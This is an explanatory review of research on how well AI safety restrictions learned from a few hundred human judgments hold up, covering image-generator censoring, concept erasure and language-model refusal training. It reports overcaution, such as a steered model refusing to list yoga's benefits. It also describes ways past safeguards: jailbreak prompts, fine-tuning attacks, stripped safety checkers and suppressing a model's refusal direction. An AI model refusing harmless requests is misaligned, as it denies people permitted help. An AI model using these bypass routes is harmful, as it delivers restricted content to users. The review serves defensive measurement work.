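# How robust are safety behaviors learned from a few hundred human judgments?

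## Where a content restriction can sit and what it means for it to hold

A content restriction is a behavior that keeps an AI model from producing a specified kind of text or image, such as nudity or instructions for building a weapon. Developers teach many of these restrictions with human judgments, in which people mark a model's outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. A restriction's feedback budget is the number of judgments used to teach it, excluding those used only to test it. Training from human feedback ordinarily takes tens of thousands of judgments, but since 2023 several research groups have taught restrictions with a few hundred or fewer. Most of them tested the result only on ordinary prompts, not on deliberate attempts to elicit the forbidden content.

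Small failure rates matter because people now use these systems on such a large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean 4,000 failures a week.

### How the models produce text and images

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far, including the user's request, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle, so the same request can get different answers. The model produces refusals the same way, and training has made their opening words very probable after certain requests.

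A text-to-image diffusion model starts with a complete picture of random noise. A separate network, the prompt encoder, turns the user's words into numbers. The main network uses those numbers to estimate which part of the picture is noise, and the sampler, the program that runs the process, subtracts a little of that noise. Removing all the noise at once is too hard, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) explains, so the sampler repeats this denoising step, typically around 50 times. In Stable Diffusion, the downloadable model used in much of this research, the steps work on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into the final image.

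*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a step as a function of the current noisy picture, the position in the schedule, the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The same description fits flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion, but not every image generator. The one OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

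### Four places for a restriction

If an image generator must not show nudity, the first place to stop a request is the chat model that receives it. In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, which calls the image generator as a tool. Developers fine-tune the language model (continue its training on new examples) to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists these refusals as the first line of defense. When the chat model declines in words, the generator never starts. Stable Diffusion on its own cannot decline in words and turns any prompt into some kind of picture.

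Guidance works later, during the denoising steps, by using an outside signal to push the emerging picture away from nudity. It leaves the weights unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues take the signal from a written list of unwanted concepts. At each step the network estimates the noise three times, once without a prompt, once with the user's prompt and once with the list. The sampler moves toward the user's prompt, and it moves away from the list only in the parts of the estimate where the prompt would lead toward something on the list. It doesn't steer away from the list in the first few steps, in order to preserve the composition.

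That method needs no human labels. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a reward model, a small network that learns from human labels to estimate how acceptable an image is. The paper calls images without the unwanted feature benign and images with it malign. It aims for a new distribution in which each image's original probability is multiplied by its estimated chance of being benign. An image with a 1% chance becomes a hundred times rarer relative to one that is certainly benign. A nude image that the reward model mistakes for a benign one becomes no rarer relative to benign images.

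A filter is a separate classifier that blocks prompts before generation or images after it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes filters of both types as the most common defenses in deployed systems. Stable Diffusion came with an image checker that withholds finished pictures. OpenAI uses several layers, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out: a language-model check before the request reaches the generator, then a monitor that inspects all incoming text and images, and the same monitor again on the finished picture. In the company's test with prompts written to produce sexual images, 10.4% of prompts to the larger model ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. With violent prompts, 83.1% ended in a safe picture. Against nudity, then, OpenAI depends far more on blocking. (The 2.5 models date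 from September 2026, and OpenAI released their successor in November.)

The last place a restriction can sit is in the image model's own weights. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer produces a named concept, for instance by training it to treat a prompt for a nude figure like a prompt for a clothed one. The user still gets a picture and may not notice the restriction. Erasure usually has no feedback budget in the sense above. Yoon and colleagues note that in the early methods, people judged the results, but their judgments were not used to train the restriction.

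### Who can remove it

A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and users only send prompts and receive outputs. A downloadable model, also called open-weight, is a file that anyone can copy and run. Some models are both. Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 [dev] for people to run on their own graphics cards, and other companies offer it as a hosted service.

| Place | What happens to a request for nudity | Who can remove it from a hosted model | Who can remove it from a downloadable model |
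|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The chat model declines | The host | Anyone, if the chat model is a separate part; otherwise, someone who changes the weights |
| Guidance | Each step steers the picture elsewhere | The host | Anyone who runs the model |
| Filter | A classifier blocks the prompt or the picture | The host | Anyone who runs the model |
| Erased weights | The model draws something else | The host | Someone who changes the weights |

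Zheng and colleagues' main argument for erasure is that once the weights are public, a user can run the generator without the filter or the guidance. According to the model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned FLUX.2 [dev] for safety and also put filters for prompts and outputs in its repository. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effect of the fine-tuning, but the filters work only if the user keeps them running.

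People do leave safety checkers out. When Schramowski and colleagues tried a public website that generated images with Stable Diffusion, they got pictures that the model's own checker would have withheld. The site's users had not removed anything, but its operator apparently had, so hosting a model protects a restriction only as far as the host wants to keep it.

### What counts as a human judgment

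The quickest judgment to collect is a label of benign or malign on a single output. Yoon and colleagues gave about 100 labels in under two minutes, 600 in no more than five minutes, and 900 on their hardest task in about 15 minutes, or roughly a second per label. They did the labelling themselves and had clear criteria, such as whether a photograph carried a watermark. Hired workers deciding whether a painting counts as nudity would probably be slower.

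In a ranking, a person puts two or more outputs in order. For a written refusal, a person writes the answer the model should have given, and the model learns to imitate it. Both take longer than labelling pictures because someone has to read or write text. Comparing 300 pairs of 100-word answers takes about four hours at 240 words a minute, and writing 300 short refusals at one a minute takes about five. A few hundred judgments can therefore take a few minutes if they are picture labels, or most of a working day if they are rankings or written refusals.

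Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, trains a reward model on human judgments and then uses its scores to adjust the main model. This usually takes more than a few hundred judgments. Yoon and colleagues cite an earlier project that used 27,000 human annotations to fine-tune Stable Diffusion so that its pictures would match their prompts better. Using fewer labels reduces the work of training but not of evaluation. Yoon and colleagues trained their reward models with tens of labels but needed thousands to evaluate them.

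### Three challenges, by the access they need

An ordinary user needs only the prompt box to reword a request, and may get restricted content without wanting it. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, without their guidance, one ambiguous prompt in 50 versions that differed only in the name of a country, and made 100 images from each. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. The researchers trace the difference to the model's training images. A restriction has to hold under such changes in wording, including when prompts are out-of-distribution (unlike the examples it was learned from).

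A deliberate search for prompts that get through also needs only the prompt box, but the searcher has a goal, patience and often a program that generates and scores attempts. Researchers call this red-teaming when they do it to measure a system's weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, developed on the target system itself, from transfer attacks, developed first on another model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack with knowledge of the defense, so showing that a restriction blocks already known prompts does not test it against adaptive attacks.

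Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a hosted service that lets customers train their own version of a model. The attacker changes the model and can then use plain prompts. Many tests leave out this attack. Zheng and colleagues exclude it because retraining can in principle bring back any erased concept, so they use "robust" to mean that their erasure holds up under changes of wording and longer lists of erased concepts. Chouldechova and colleagues also exclude attacks through weights or fine-tuning, because measuring them takes a different setup.

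### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield restricted content. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies count requests rather than individual tries, and score a request as a success if any of its tries works. In one published comparison of two attacks on the same language model, the first scored 0.89 and the second 0.31, but the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one. We can't tell from these scores which attack is better, because more tries raise the chance of success. If a prompt for nudity gets through 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

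A person, a classifier or another language model must also judge whether each output breaks the rule, and the judge's errors affect the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on half of the requests, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the safe outputs, which gives a measured rate of 0.46. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 0.60. The rate also depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Schramowski and colleagues used an image classifier to detect exposed genitals, and a judge that also counted bare breasts would presumably have reported more nudity in the same pictures.

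The third thing a reader needs to know is what access the attacker has, because a harm rate measured with people typing prompts does not predict the effect of fine-tuning. More generally, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, so changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

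Kaur also calculates how much a perfect score reveals about a system's failure rate. Suppose a system passes 520 test prompts without a failure, and its true failure rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, with both considered equally likely before the test. The result lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 43%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same result lowers it to about 7%. A test of this size therefore provides a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

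A generator that blocked every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also block every harmless request. Blocking or declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a ban on nudity might cause it for medical drawings or photographs of classical sculpture. In 2025, OpenAI measured both safety and over-refusal for GPT-4o's image generation, first with filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. On conversations from hired red-teamers, the refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not over-refusing from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the safety score rose from 0.929 to 0.932 and the score for not over-refusing fell only from 0.996 to 0.993.

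## Experiments that restrict image models with a few hundred labels

In 2023, Yoon and colleagues restricted five image generators, using between 60 and about 900 feedback labels for each. The share of malign images fell from 11–69% to 0.4–1.4%. They let each generator run and counted the malign images, so the results describe ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to get past the restriction.

### From labels to guidance

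With p_data(x) for a picture's original probability and r(x) for its chance of being benign, the distribution that Yoon and colleagues aim for is

p_censor(x) ∝ p_data(x) · r(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying by r(x) makes the total smaller than 1, so every product needs the same scaling up.

The sampler can't apply this formula directly, because at each step the diffusion model only estimates the noise in the current picture, x_t. But that estimate also contains a direction, since removing noise moves the picture toward more probable ones. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the direction for p_data · r is the model's own direction plus the direction in which log r rises fastest. The corrected noise estimate is

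ε̂(x_t) = ε(x_t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r_t(x_t)

Here ε(x_t) is the model's own estimate, and ∇ log r_t(x_t) is the change to the picture that raises the logarithm of the reward model's score fastest. The factor √(1 − α_t), the size of the noise at time t, puts the two terms on the same scale.

The guidance weight ω sets how strongly the reward model influences sampling. With ω = 1, the sampler approximately draws from p_censor. With larger weights, its target is p_data(x) · r(x)^ω, which makes lower-scoring pictures even less likely. At a weight of 1, a picture scored 0.9 keeps nine times as much of its original probability as one scored 0.1, and at a weight of 2 it keeps 81 times as much. The researchers used a weight of 1 for handwritten digits, 4 for Stable Diffusion and 5 for photographs of fish.

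A reward model trained only on finished pictures guides generation poorly while the picture is still mostly noise. For the digits and the fish, the researchers therefore trained it on labelled pictures with varying amounts of noise added. For the other three tasks, they used the noise estimate to predict the finished picture and scored that prediction with the reward model. This second method has no mathematical guarantee, but it let them start from an existing image classifier.

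Their best results also required extra computation during sampling. In all five tasks, they ran each denoising step four times, adding noise back between runs, a method they call recurrence. In three tasks, they also adjusted the predicted picture directly to raise its score.

### Making scarce labels go further

In four of the tasks, most pictures were benign from the start, so a random sample contained few malign examples. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of five reward models. All five learned from the same malign pictures, but each had its own random sample of benign ones, equal in number to the malign. The final score is the product of the five scores, so a single low score can make it low. If four models give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the product is about 0.07.

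When used to suppress stray text in Stable Diffusion images, one reward model trained on 100 malign and 100 benign images left 7.10% of images malign. An ensemble of five such models left 3.86%, and adding recurrence reduced that to 1.24%. The single model ran at five times the guidance weight to match the ensemble, so a difference in total guidance weight does not explain the ensemble's advantage. One model trained on all the labels at once, with about 500 benign images instead of 100, left 7.95% malign. The extra benign labels evidently helped little when used this way, and malign examples were in short supply.

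The training also penalized mistaking a malign picture for a benign one ten times as heavily as the reverse, and fifty times as heavily for the digits. This makes a reward model more likely to label pictures malign, which should lower the malign rate but also suppress some harmless pictures. The size of that loss is unclear, because the researchers judged the variety of the remaining pictures only by looking at them.

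Pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, needed another approach because 68.6% of those the generator produced were malign, meaning they contained a human face. The generator was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and most of its tench photographs show people holding up their catch. The researchers labelled 10 malign and 10 benign pictures, trained a reward model on them, used it to guide the generation of new pictures, and labelled 10 more of each kind from those. The share of pictures with faces fell to 17.8% after one round, 7.5% after two, and 2.2% after three. Adding recurrence and the direct adjustment lowered it to 1.0%.

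When all 60 labels instead came from the unrestricted generator, 6.8% of the pictures had faces, about three times the share after three rounds. Labels from later rounds are more useful because they include faces that the previous reward model missed. Red-teamers also collect failures for developers to train on, but the failures in this experiment came from random sampling. Someone searching for faces might find kinds that random sampling rarely produces.

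For watermarks, bedrooms and Stable Diffusion, the reward models started from ResNet18, a network that other researchers had trained to sort over a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Yoon and colleagues replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network on their own labels. When they tried the bedroom task with a network that started from random weights, it learned its training pictures perfectly but recognized only 71% of new malign pictures and 43% of new benign ones. With guidance from that network, 15.7% of bedrooms were malign, compared with 12.6% without guidance. They had also changed the network's design and how it handled noise, so the missing pretraining may not explain the whole failure. Still, the pretrained bedroom model relied on a very large amount of earlier labelling by other people, in addition to the 15 minutes of labelling for this task.

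### The five restrictions

| Restriction | Labels | Time | Malign before | Malign after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | About 100 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 malign, up to about 150 benign | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of tench | 60 | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" pictures of bedrooms | About 900 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
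| Stray text in Stable Diffusion | About 600 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Each final rate is an average over five trials of 500 pictures, or 1,000 for the tench. The rate for Stable Diffusion is 31 pictures out of 2,500. Such counts carry some sampling uncertainty, but the reductions are far too large to be due to chance.

These reductions were also in fairly easy targets. Apart from the faces, which could be a privacy problem, nothing on the list would harm anyone. For watermarks, the researchers counted a church picture as malign only if it showed the central logo or web address of one stock-photo company, Shutterstock. They ignored other companies' watermarks because those appeared too rarely. The bedrooms needed seven written criteria, including distorted beds and bent walls, and a list of oddities to accept, such as garbled writing.

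Four of the five generators don't take written prompts. Three each produce only one kind of picture, and the tench generator takes only a category, so experiments on them can't show whether a restriction holds when a prompt is reworded. Stable Diffusion does take prompts, but Yoon and colleagues used only one, which asked for a photo of a human. They didn't test whether the restriction on stray text would hold for a photo of two people or a street, let alone for a prompt that asked for text.

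Their introduction gives unrequested nudity as an example of the problem, and according to the captions, they blacked out undressed bodies in their Stable Diffusion samples for publication. However, they trained the restriction on that model to prevent text in its images. The paper and its appendices report no tests with adversarial prompts. The safety appendix discusses a different danger, that someone could reverse the guidance to steer a model toward harmful pictures.

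In one test in the appendices, the researchers used 30 screenshots of churches from Shutterstock's website as the malign examples, instead of labelling watermarked pictures from the generator. The malign rate fell to 1.4%, somewhat worse than the 0.76% they got with the generator's own pictures. This matters because a developer may want to forbid something that the model almost never produces unprompted. The test also shows that what a reward model learns from real photographs can carry over to generated ones, at least for a logo that looks the same in both.

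### Guiding a picture or throwing it away

A developer could also use a reward model as a filter, by generating pictures without guidance and rejecting those that score too low. Yoon and colleagues compared filtering with guidance on pictures of tench, using the reward models from the first round of labelling. When they rejected every picture that scored below 0.5, 32.0% of the accepted pictures still contained faces, compared with 17.8% of the pictures generated with guidance.

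The filter accepted only 28.2% of the pictures. Since 68.6% of the unfiltered pictures had faces, it let through about 13% of the pictures with faces and rejected about 39% of those without. A stricter threshold of 0.8 hardly helped, as 29.8% of the accepted pictures still had faces. The reward models must therefore have given high scores to many of the faces they missed, and no threshold can fix such errors. Guidance probably did better because it changes a doubtful picture as it forms, whereas a filter can only choose among pictures the generator already makes.

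Rejection and guidance performed more similarly on the bedrooms, with the better-trained ensemble. Rejection left 4.16% of pictures broken at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.30% at 0.8. Guidance by the ensemble left 4.56% broken by itself and beat rejection only when combined with recurrence and the direct adjustment, which lowered the figure to 1.36%. Those additions add computing time, since running every step four times takes roughly as much computation as making four pictures. At the 0.8 threshold, the filter accepted 55.8% of the bedrooms, so it needed fewer than two attempts on average for each picture it kept.

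This comparison shows that a weak reward model can be more useful as a guide than as a filter when nobody is attacking either. It provides little evidence about the filters that companies deploy, which learn from far more data than the 20 labels used in the first tench round.

### Nudity, with 650 judgments from five people

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, tried to restrict content that people actually want restricted. They also used human judgments to change the model's weights, so their method is concept erasure with a feedback budget. They wanted human judgments because most erasure methods define the forbidden concept with a word, and a word such as "nudity" doesn't settle whether a classical painting or a swimsuit photograph counts.

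The researchers first generated pictures with Stable Diffusion from 100 prompts that asked for nudity in different words. Five paid annotators gave 650 responses on 450 of these pictures within three hours. Each judgment took 10 to 15 seconds, at least ten times as long as a label for the bedrooms. Written guidelines told the annotators to sort the pictures into four groups: exposed bodies, bodies covered in a sexual way, bodies covered in an acceptable setting such as a beach, and pictures safe for children. The researchers counted the first two groups as malign and discarded pictures too distorted to judge.

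Even with guidelines, the annotators did not always agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The annotators scored 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often people used each label, and 0.67 on Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would pick every label equally often. If these scores are for the final division into malign and benign, a Randolph's kappa of 0.67 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 84% of the time. A restriction learned from such labels has no single human standard to match, and Kim and colleagues warn that large disagreements can spoil the training.

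The researchers then trained a small reward model, which here gave higher scores to more objectionable pictures. It worked on the output of CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, so here too a few hundred labels built on much earlier training. The researchers used the 50 generated pictures with the highest scores to learn a new token, a made-up word that exists only as a list of numbers inside the prompt encoder. They adjusted the numbers until the token made Stable Diffusion produce pictures like those 50, and all the human feedback reaches the model through this one token.

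The last step, self-distillation, removes what the token stands for. A copy of the model, the student, estimates the noise in a picture once with the token as its prompt and once with no prompt. Training minimizes

‖ε(x_t; token) − ε(x_t; no prompt)‖²

by changing only the estimate with the token, until the token has no more effect than an empty prompt. A second copy, the teacher, generates the training pictures and slowly follows the student's weights. What it generates from the token therefore shows whatever the training has not yet removed. The changes affect only the layers that connect words to the picture, and the teacher becomes the finished model.

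### What the judgments added

Kim and colleagues tested the result by generating 5,000 pictures with the 50-country test of Schramowski and colleagues. They checked the pictures with NudeNet, a program for recognizing nudity. Its classifier judged whether each picture as a whole was unsafe, and its detector looked for exposed body parts. They also tried other people's methods with the token in place of the word for the concept.

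| Method | Judged unsafe, with a word | Judged unsafe, with the token | Exposed parts, with a word | Exposed parts, with the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 74.18% | – | 32.14% | – |
| Negative prompt | 30.68% | 5.14% | 3.86% | 4.76% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 58.08% | 42.98% | 9.84% | 15.58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 51.50% | 61.32% | 27.78% | 34.72% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 32.30% | 14.76% | 7.36% | 9.32% |
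| Self-distillation | 2.78% | 0.28% | 0.60% | 0.32% |

A negative prompt steers each denoising step away from an unwanted concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method from 2023, does the same for a written list of concepts. Forget-Me-Not and Unified Concept Editing erase concepts by editing how the model responds to particular words.

Self-distillation, the researchers' own removal method, cut the share of unsafe pictures from 74.18% to 2.78% using an ordinary word and no human labels. Using the token learned from human feedback instead cut the share to 0.28%, or from 139 pictures to 14. Most of the reduction therefore came from the removal method.

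Some of that improvement came from having a learned token at all. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues ignored the judgments and learned the token from randomly chosen pictures. The share judged unsafe was then 1.74 percentage points higher than with feedback, or 2.02%, and the share with exposed body parts was 0.04 points higher. Using the judgments therefore removed about 87 unsafe pictures out of 5,000, but only two with exposed body parts. That makes sense because the word already covers plain nudity, and the annotators were most needed for suggestive pictures. For a developer whose rule forbids only exposed bodies, the 650 judgments made almost no difference in this test.

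The token made some methods worse, including Forget-Me-Not, which worsened on both measures. The classifier's rate fell in eight of the nine methods and variants that the researchers tried on nudity, but the detector found more exposed body parts in six. The classifier's results alone would therefore suggest that feedback nearly always helps. The two measures can differ because the annotators also marked covered but sexual pictures as malign, so the token may represent something broader than nakedness. The researchers also report that the classifier has many false positives, and they raised its threshold for that reason.

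Feedback also backfired in some of their experiments on painters' styles. For each painter, 15 people gave 40 rankings of five pictures, each of which supplied ten pairwise comparisons. After Unified Concept Editing removed Leonid Afremov's style by name, a classifier still attributed 44.7% of the pictures to him. When the method used the token instead of the name, the figure was 92.5%, probably because the method edits the response to the exact input it receives, and the test prompts contained the painter's name rather than the token. Self-distillation did better with feedback for all three painters. For Edward Hopper, the share of pictures attributed to him fell from 40.4% to 19.8%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten possible painters.

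The quality of harmless pictures seems to have dropped little. For 10,000 everyday captions, the model with the token and the model restricted by a word produced about equally realistic pictures, which matched the captions almost equally well. But everyday captions seldom come close to the forbidden concept, and the researchers didn't measure what happened to requests for beach photographs or medical drawings.

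The nudity test changed only the country in the prompt, so it covers a narrow kind of rewording. For bleeding, Kim and colleagues used more varied prompts that people had shared online, some of which had got past Stable Diffusion's own image checker. Their classifier flagged 65.77% of pictures from the unrestricted model, 30.84% after self-distillation with a word, and 23.36% with the token. The classifier often flags harmless pictures, so these rates are not comparable with those for nudity. Still, 23.36% is far higher than the 0.28% in the nudity test, and it comes from the more varied prompts.

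The appendices also show sample pictures generated from explicit prompts that users had shared. Nearly all of these pictures were harmless after the restriction, but the appendices give no rate. Nobody searched for prompts that would defeat this particular model. In *ASCG*, Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) later tested self-distillation without the human-feedback token on three collections of adversarial prompts, and full nudity appeared in 4% to 16% of the pictures.

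### Later experiments with small budgets

The most direct successor to Yoon and colleagues' work is an engineering paper, *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*. Kim, Park and Kim (2025) guided a generator of structural designs away from loose pieces of material and parts that miss their supports. They often used fewer than 100 labels, collected in sessions of under two minutes. They evaluated the method by inspecting selected failures of the original generator, because a large random test would have needed much more labelling. Testing without an attacker is reasonable here, since a bracket designer has no reason to attack such a system.

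Other researchers have used human labels to fine-tune the image model itself. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) describes a safety experiment in which one person labelled pictures and another checked the labels. Its evidence that the model became safe is a set of example pictures. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method needs 5,000 to 10,000 judgments per task.

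Hiranaka and colleagues fine-tuned an image model with about 500 human labels. In each round, a person sorts a batch of new pictures into good and bad and chooses the best one. A small network learns to place good pictures near the best one and bad pictures farther away, and a picture's closeness to the best one becomes its reward in fine-tuning. This graded reward is more detailed than a yes or no. On a task about drawing a narcissus by a spring, it led to 91% success, compared with 78% for yes-or-no rewards.

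For safety, they trained Stable Diffusion on one suggestive prompt and tested it on 14 other prompts that might produce unsafe pictures. The share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. This is better evidence about rewording than a test on the training prompt, since the restriction carried over to prompts that weren't used in training. But 13% of the pictures were still unsafe, even though no one was trying to get around the restriction.

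Part of that result may come from the starting noise rather than the weights. During training, the method saves the random noise that produced the approved pictures and starts new pictures from slight variations of it. The researchers did the same in the safety test. Someone who downloaded the fine-tuned model could start from ordinary random noise instead, and the 87.0% does not measure how safe those pictures would be.

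*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) tests an image-based method against adversarial prompts. The method erases a concept by training on paired images, because a restriction tied to a word can fail when the prompt avoids that word. The researchers report that it resisted the prompt attacks they tried, but they still recommend combining it with other safeguards, such as an image checker, because new attacks might succeed.

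## Experiments that teach language models to refuse from small datasets

A few hundred examples can also teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. In most of these experiments, though, another language model wrote the example refusals, so a dataset of 500 examples may not contain 500 human judgments.

### Refusals mixed into ordinary training

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, were the first to clearly measure how many safety examples a model needs. They started with LLaMA and Falcon, downloadable models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They fine-tuned these on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, mostly refusals. Without any safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

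Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The researchers measured harmfulness with a language model they had trained on hired red-teamers' ratings to score answers from 0 (harmless) to 4. With 500 safety examples, LLaMA averaged 1.22 on malicious instructions. This is an average score, not a share of unsafe answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 44 out of 50. OpenAI's moderation classifier showed the same downward trend, and scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

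The safety examples made the models worse at handling harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 such prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

They also tested whether the phrasing of the training requests mattered. Their harmful requests had originally been questions, which they rewrote as instructions before training. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. Refusal learned from questions therefore carried over only partly to instructions, even though the requests weren't disguised. Training on an even mix of the two worked about as well as training on instructions alone. The researchers did not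 test adversarial attacks, and they expected expert attackers to find ways past the refusals.

### More examples, and harmless look-alikes

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the amount of safety data in smaller steps. They used a newer LLaMA model that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It gave unsafe answers to 2.75% of 2,000 harmful test prompts after training on 600 safety examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. Throughout, it refused between 11.4% and 13.0% of 500 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. These results don't include a model trained on zero safety examples, so they don't show how much difference the first 600 made.

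The harmful test prompts and the training examples both came from TRIDENT, a machine-written collection. TRIDENT includes jailbreak tactics, which are ways of wording a harmful request to avoid a refusal. The test therefore included adversarial prompts, but of the same kinds as those in training.

To reduce over-refusal, Li, Yu and colleagues combined 1,200 safety examples with 1,200 harmless look-alikes, each with a suitable answer. The model's refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts fell from 12.0% to 1.4% (53 fewer refusals), while its rate of unsafe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts rose from 0.85% to 1.10% (five more unsafe answers).

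Training on the same 2,400 examples worked less well on test prompts from other sources. On two public collections that report plain and jailbreak prompts separately, the unsafe rates were 1.6% and 7.6% for plain prompts, and 3.2% and 12.5% for jailbreaks. On five collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal ranged from 10.5% to 51.9%. For these tests, the researchers trained with a learning rate ten times higher, which changes the weights more at each step, so the unfamiliar prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, an over-refusal rate of 1.4% on one set of harmless prompts doesn't predict the rate on another.

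The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Li, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 2,400 random examples from one part of TRIDENT, after which its average unsafe rate on the public collections was 2.3%. Using all 19,000 examples from that part lowered the rate only to 2.0%. With WildJailbreak, a collection built on jailbreak tactics from real users, the rate was 17.7% after training on 2,400 random examples and 10.8% after training on all 262,000.

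They also compared ways of choosing 1,200 examples from a larger pool. Their method selects short prompts that together cover as many safety-related features as possible. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. On one public collection of jailbreak prompts, the unsafe rate was 10.0% with this selection and 19.7% with a random one.

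### The refusal direction

A few hundred examples may be enough because the model has already learned much about harm from its earlier training. Bianchi and colleagues saw a sign of this in LLaMA before giving it any safety examples. It gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to argue for the claim.

More direct evidence comes from the activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 downloadable chat models that had already been through safety training. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

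r = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer of the network and at several token positions just after the instruction, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the most effective r. This r is the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that mediates refusal. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed r, the models complied with harmful requests.

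*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and tasks the model can't do, and finds a different direction for each. Steering along any of these directions still produces the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each produce refusals, and Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If so, training on a small dataset may only need to strengthen the connection between the model's existing representation of harm and its existing ability to refuse.

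### Amplifying an existing ability to refuse

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four chat models using the refusal direction and 100 harmful prompts, without written refusals. It first made a teacher for each model by adding the direction to the model's activations. The teachers refused almost everything, including at least 96% of 805 harmless requests.

The researchers then compared each teacher's probabilities for the next token with the original model's. They picked the 50 tokens that the direction promoted most consistently, including pieces of words such as "Sorry" and "illegal". A copy of the original model, the student, answered each harmful prompt eight times. At each token of those answers, training minimized

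Σ p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

where the sum runs over the 50 chosen tokens v. This pulls the student's probabilities for those tokens toward the teacher's. It puts no direct pressure on the rest of the vocabulary, which the model needs for other tasks.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
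|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 2.24% | 3.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 1.37% | 2.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.11% | 2.24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 1.61% | 1.24% |

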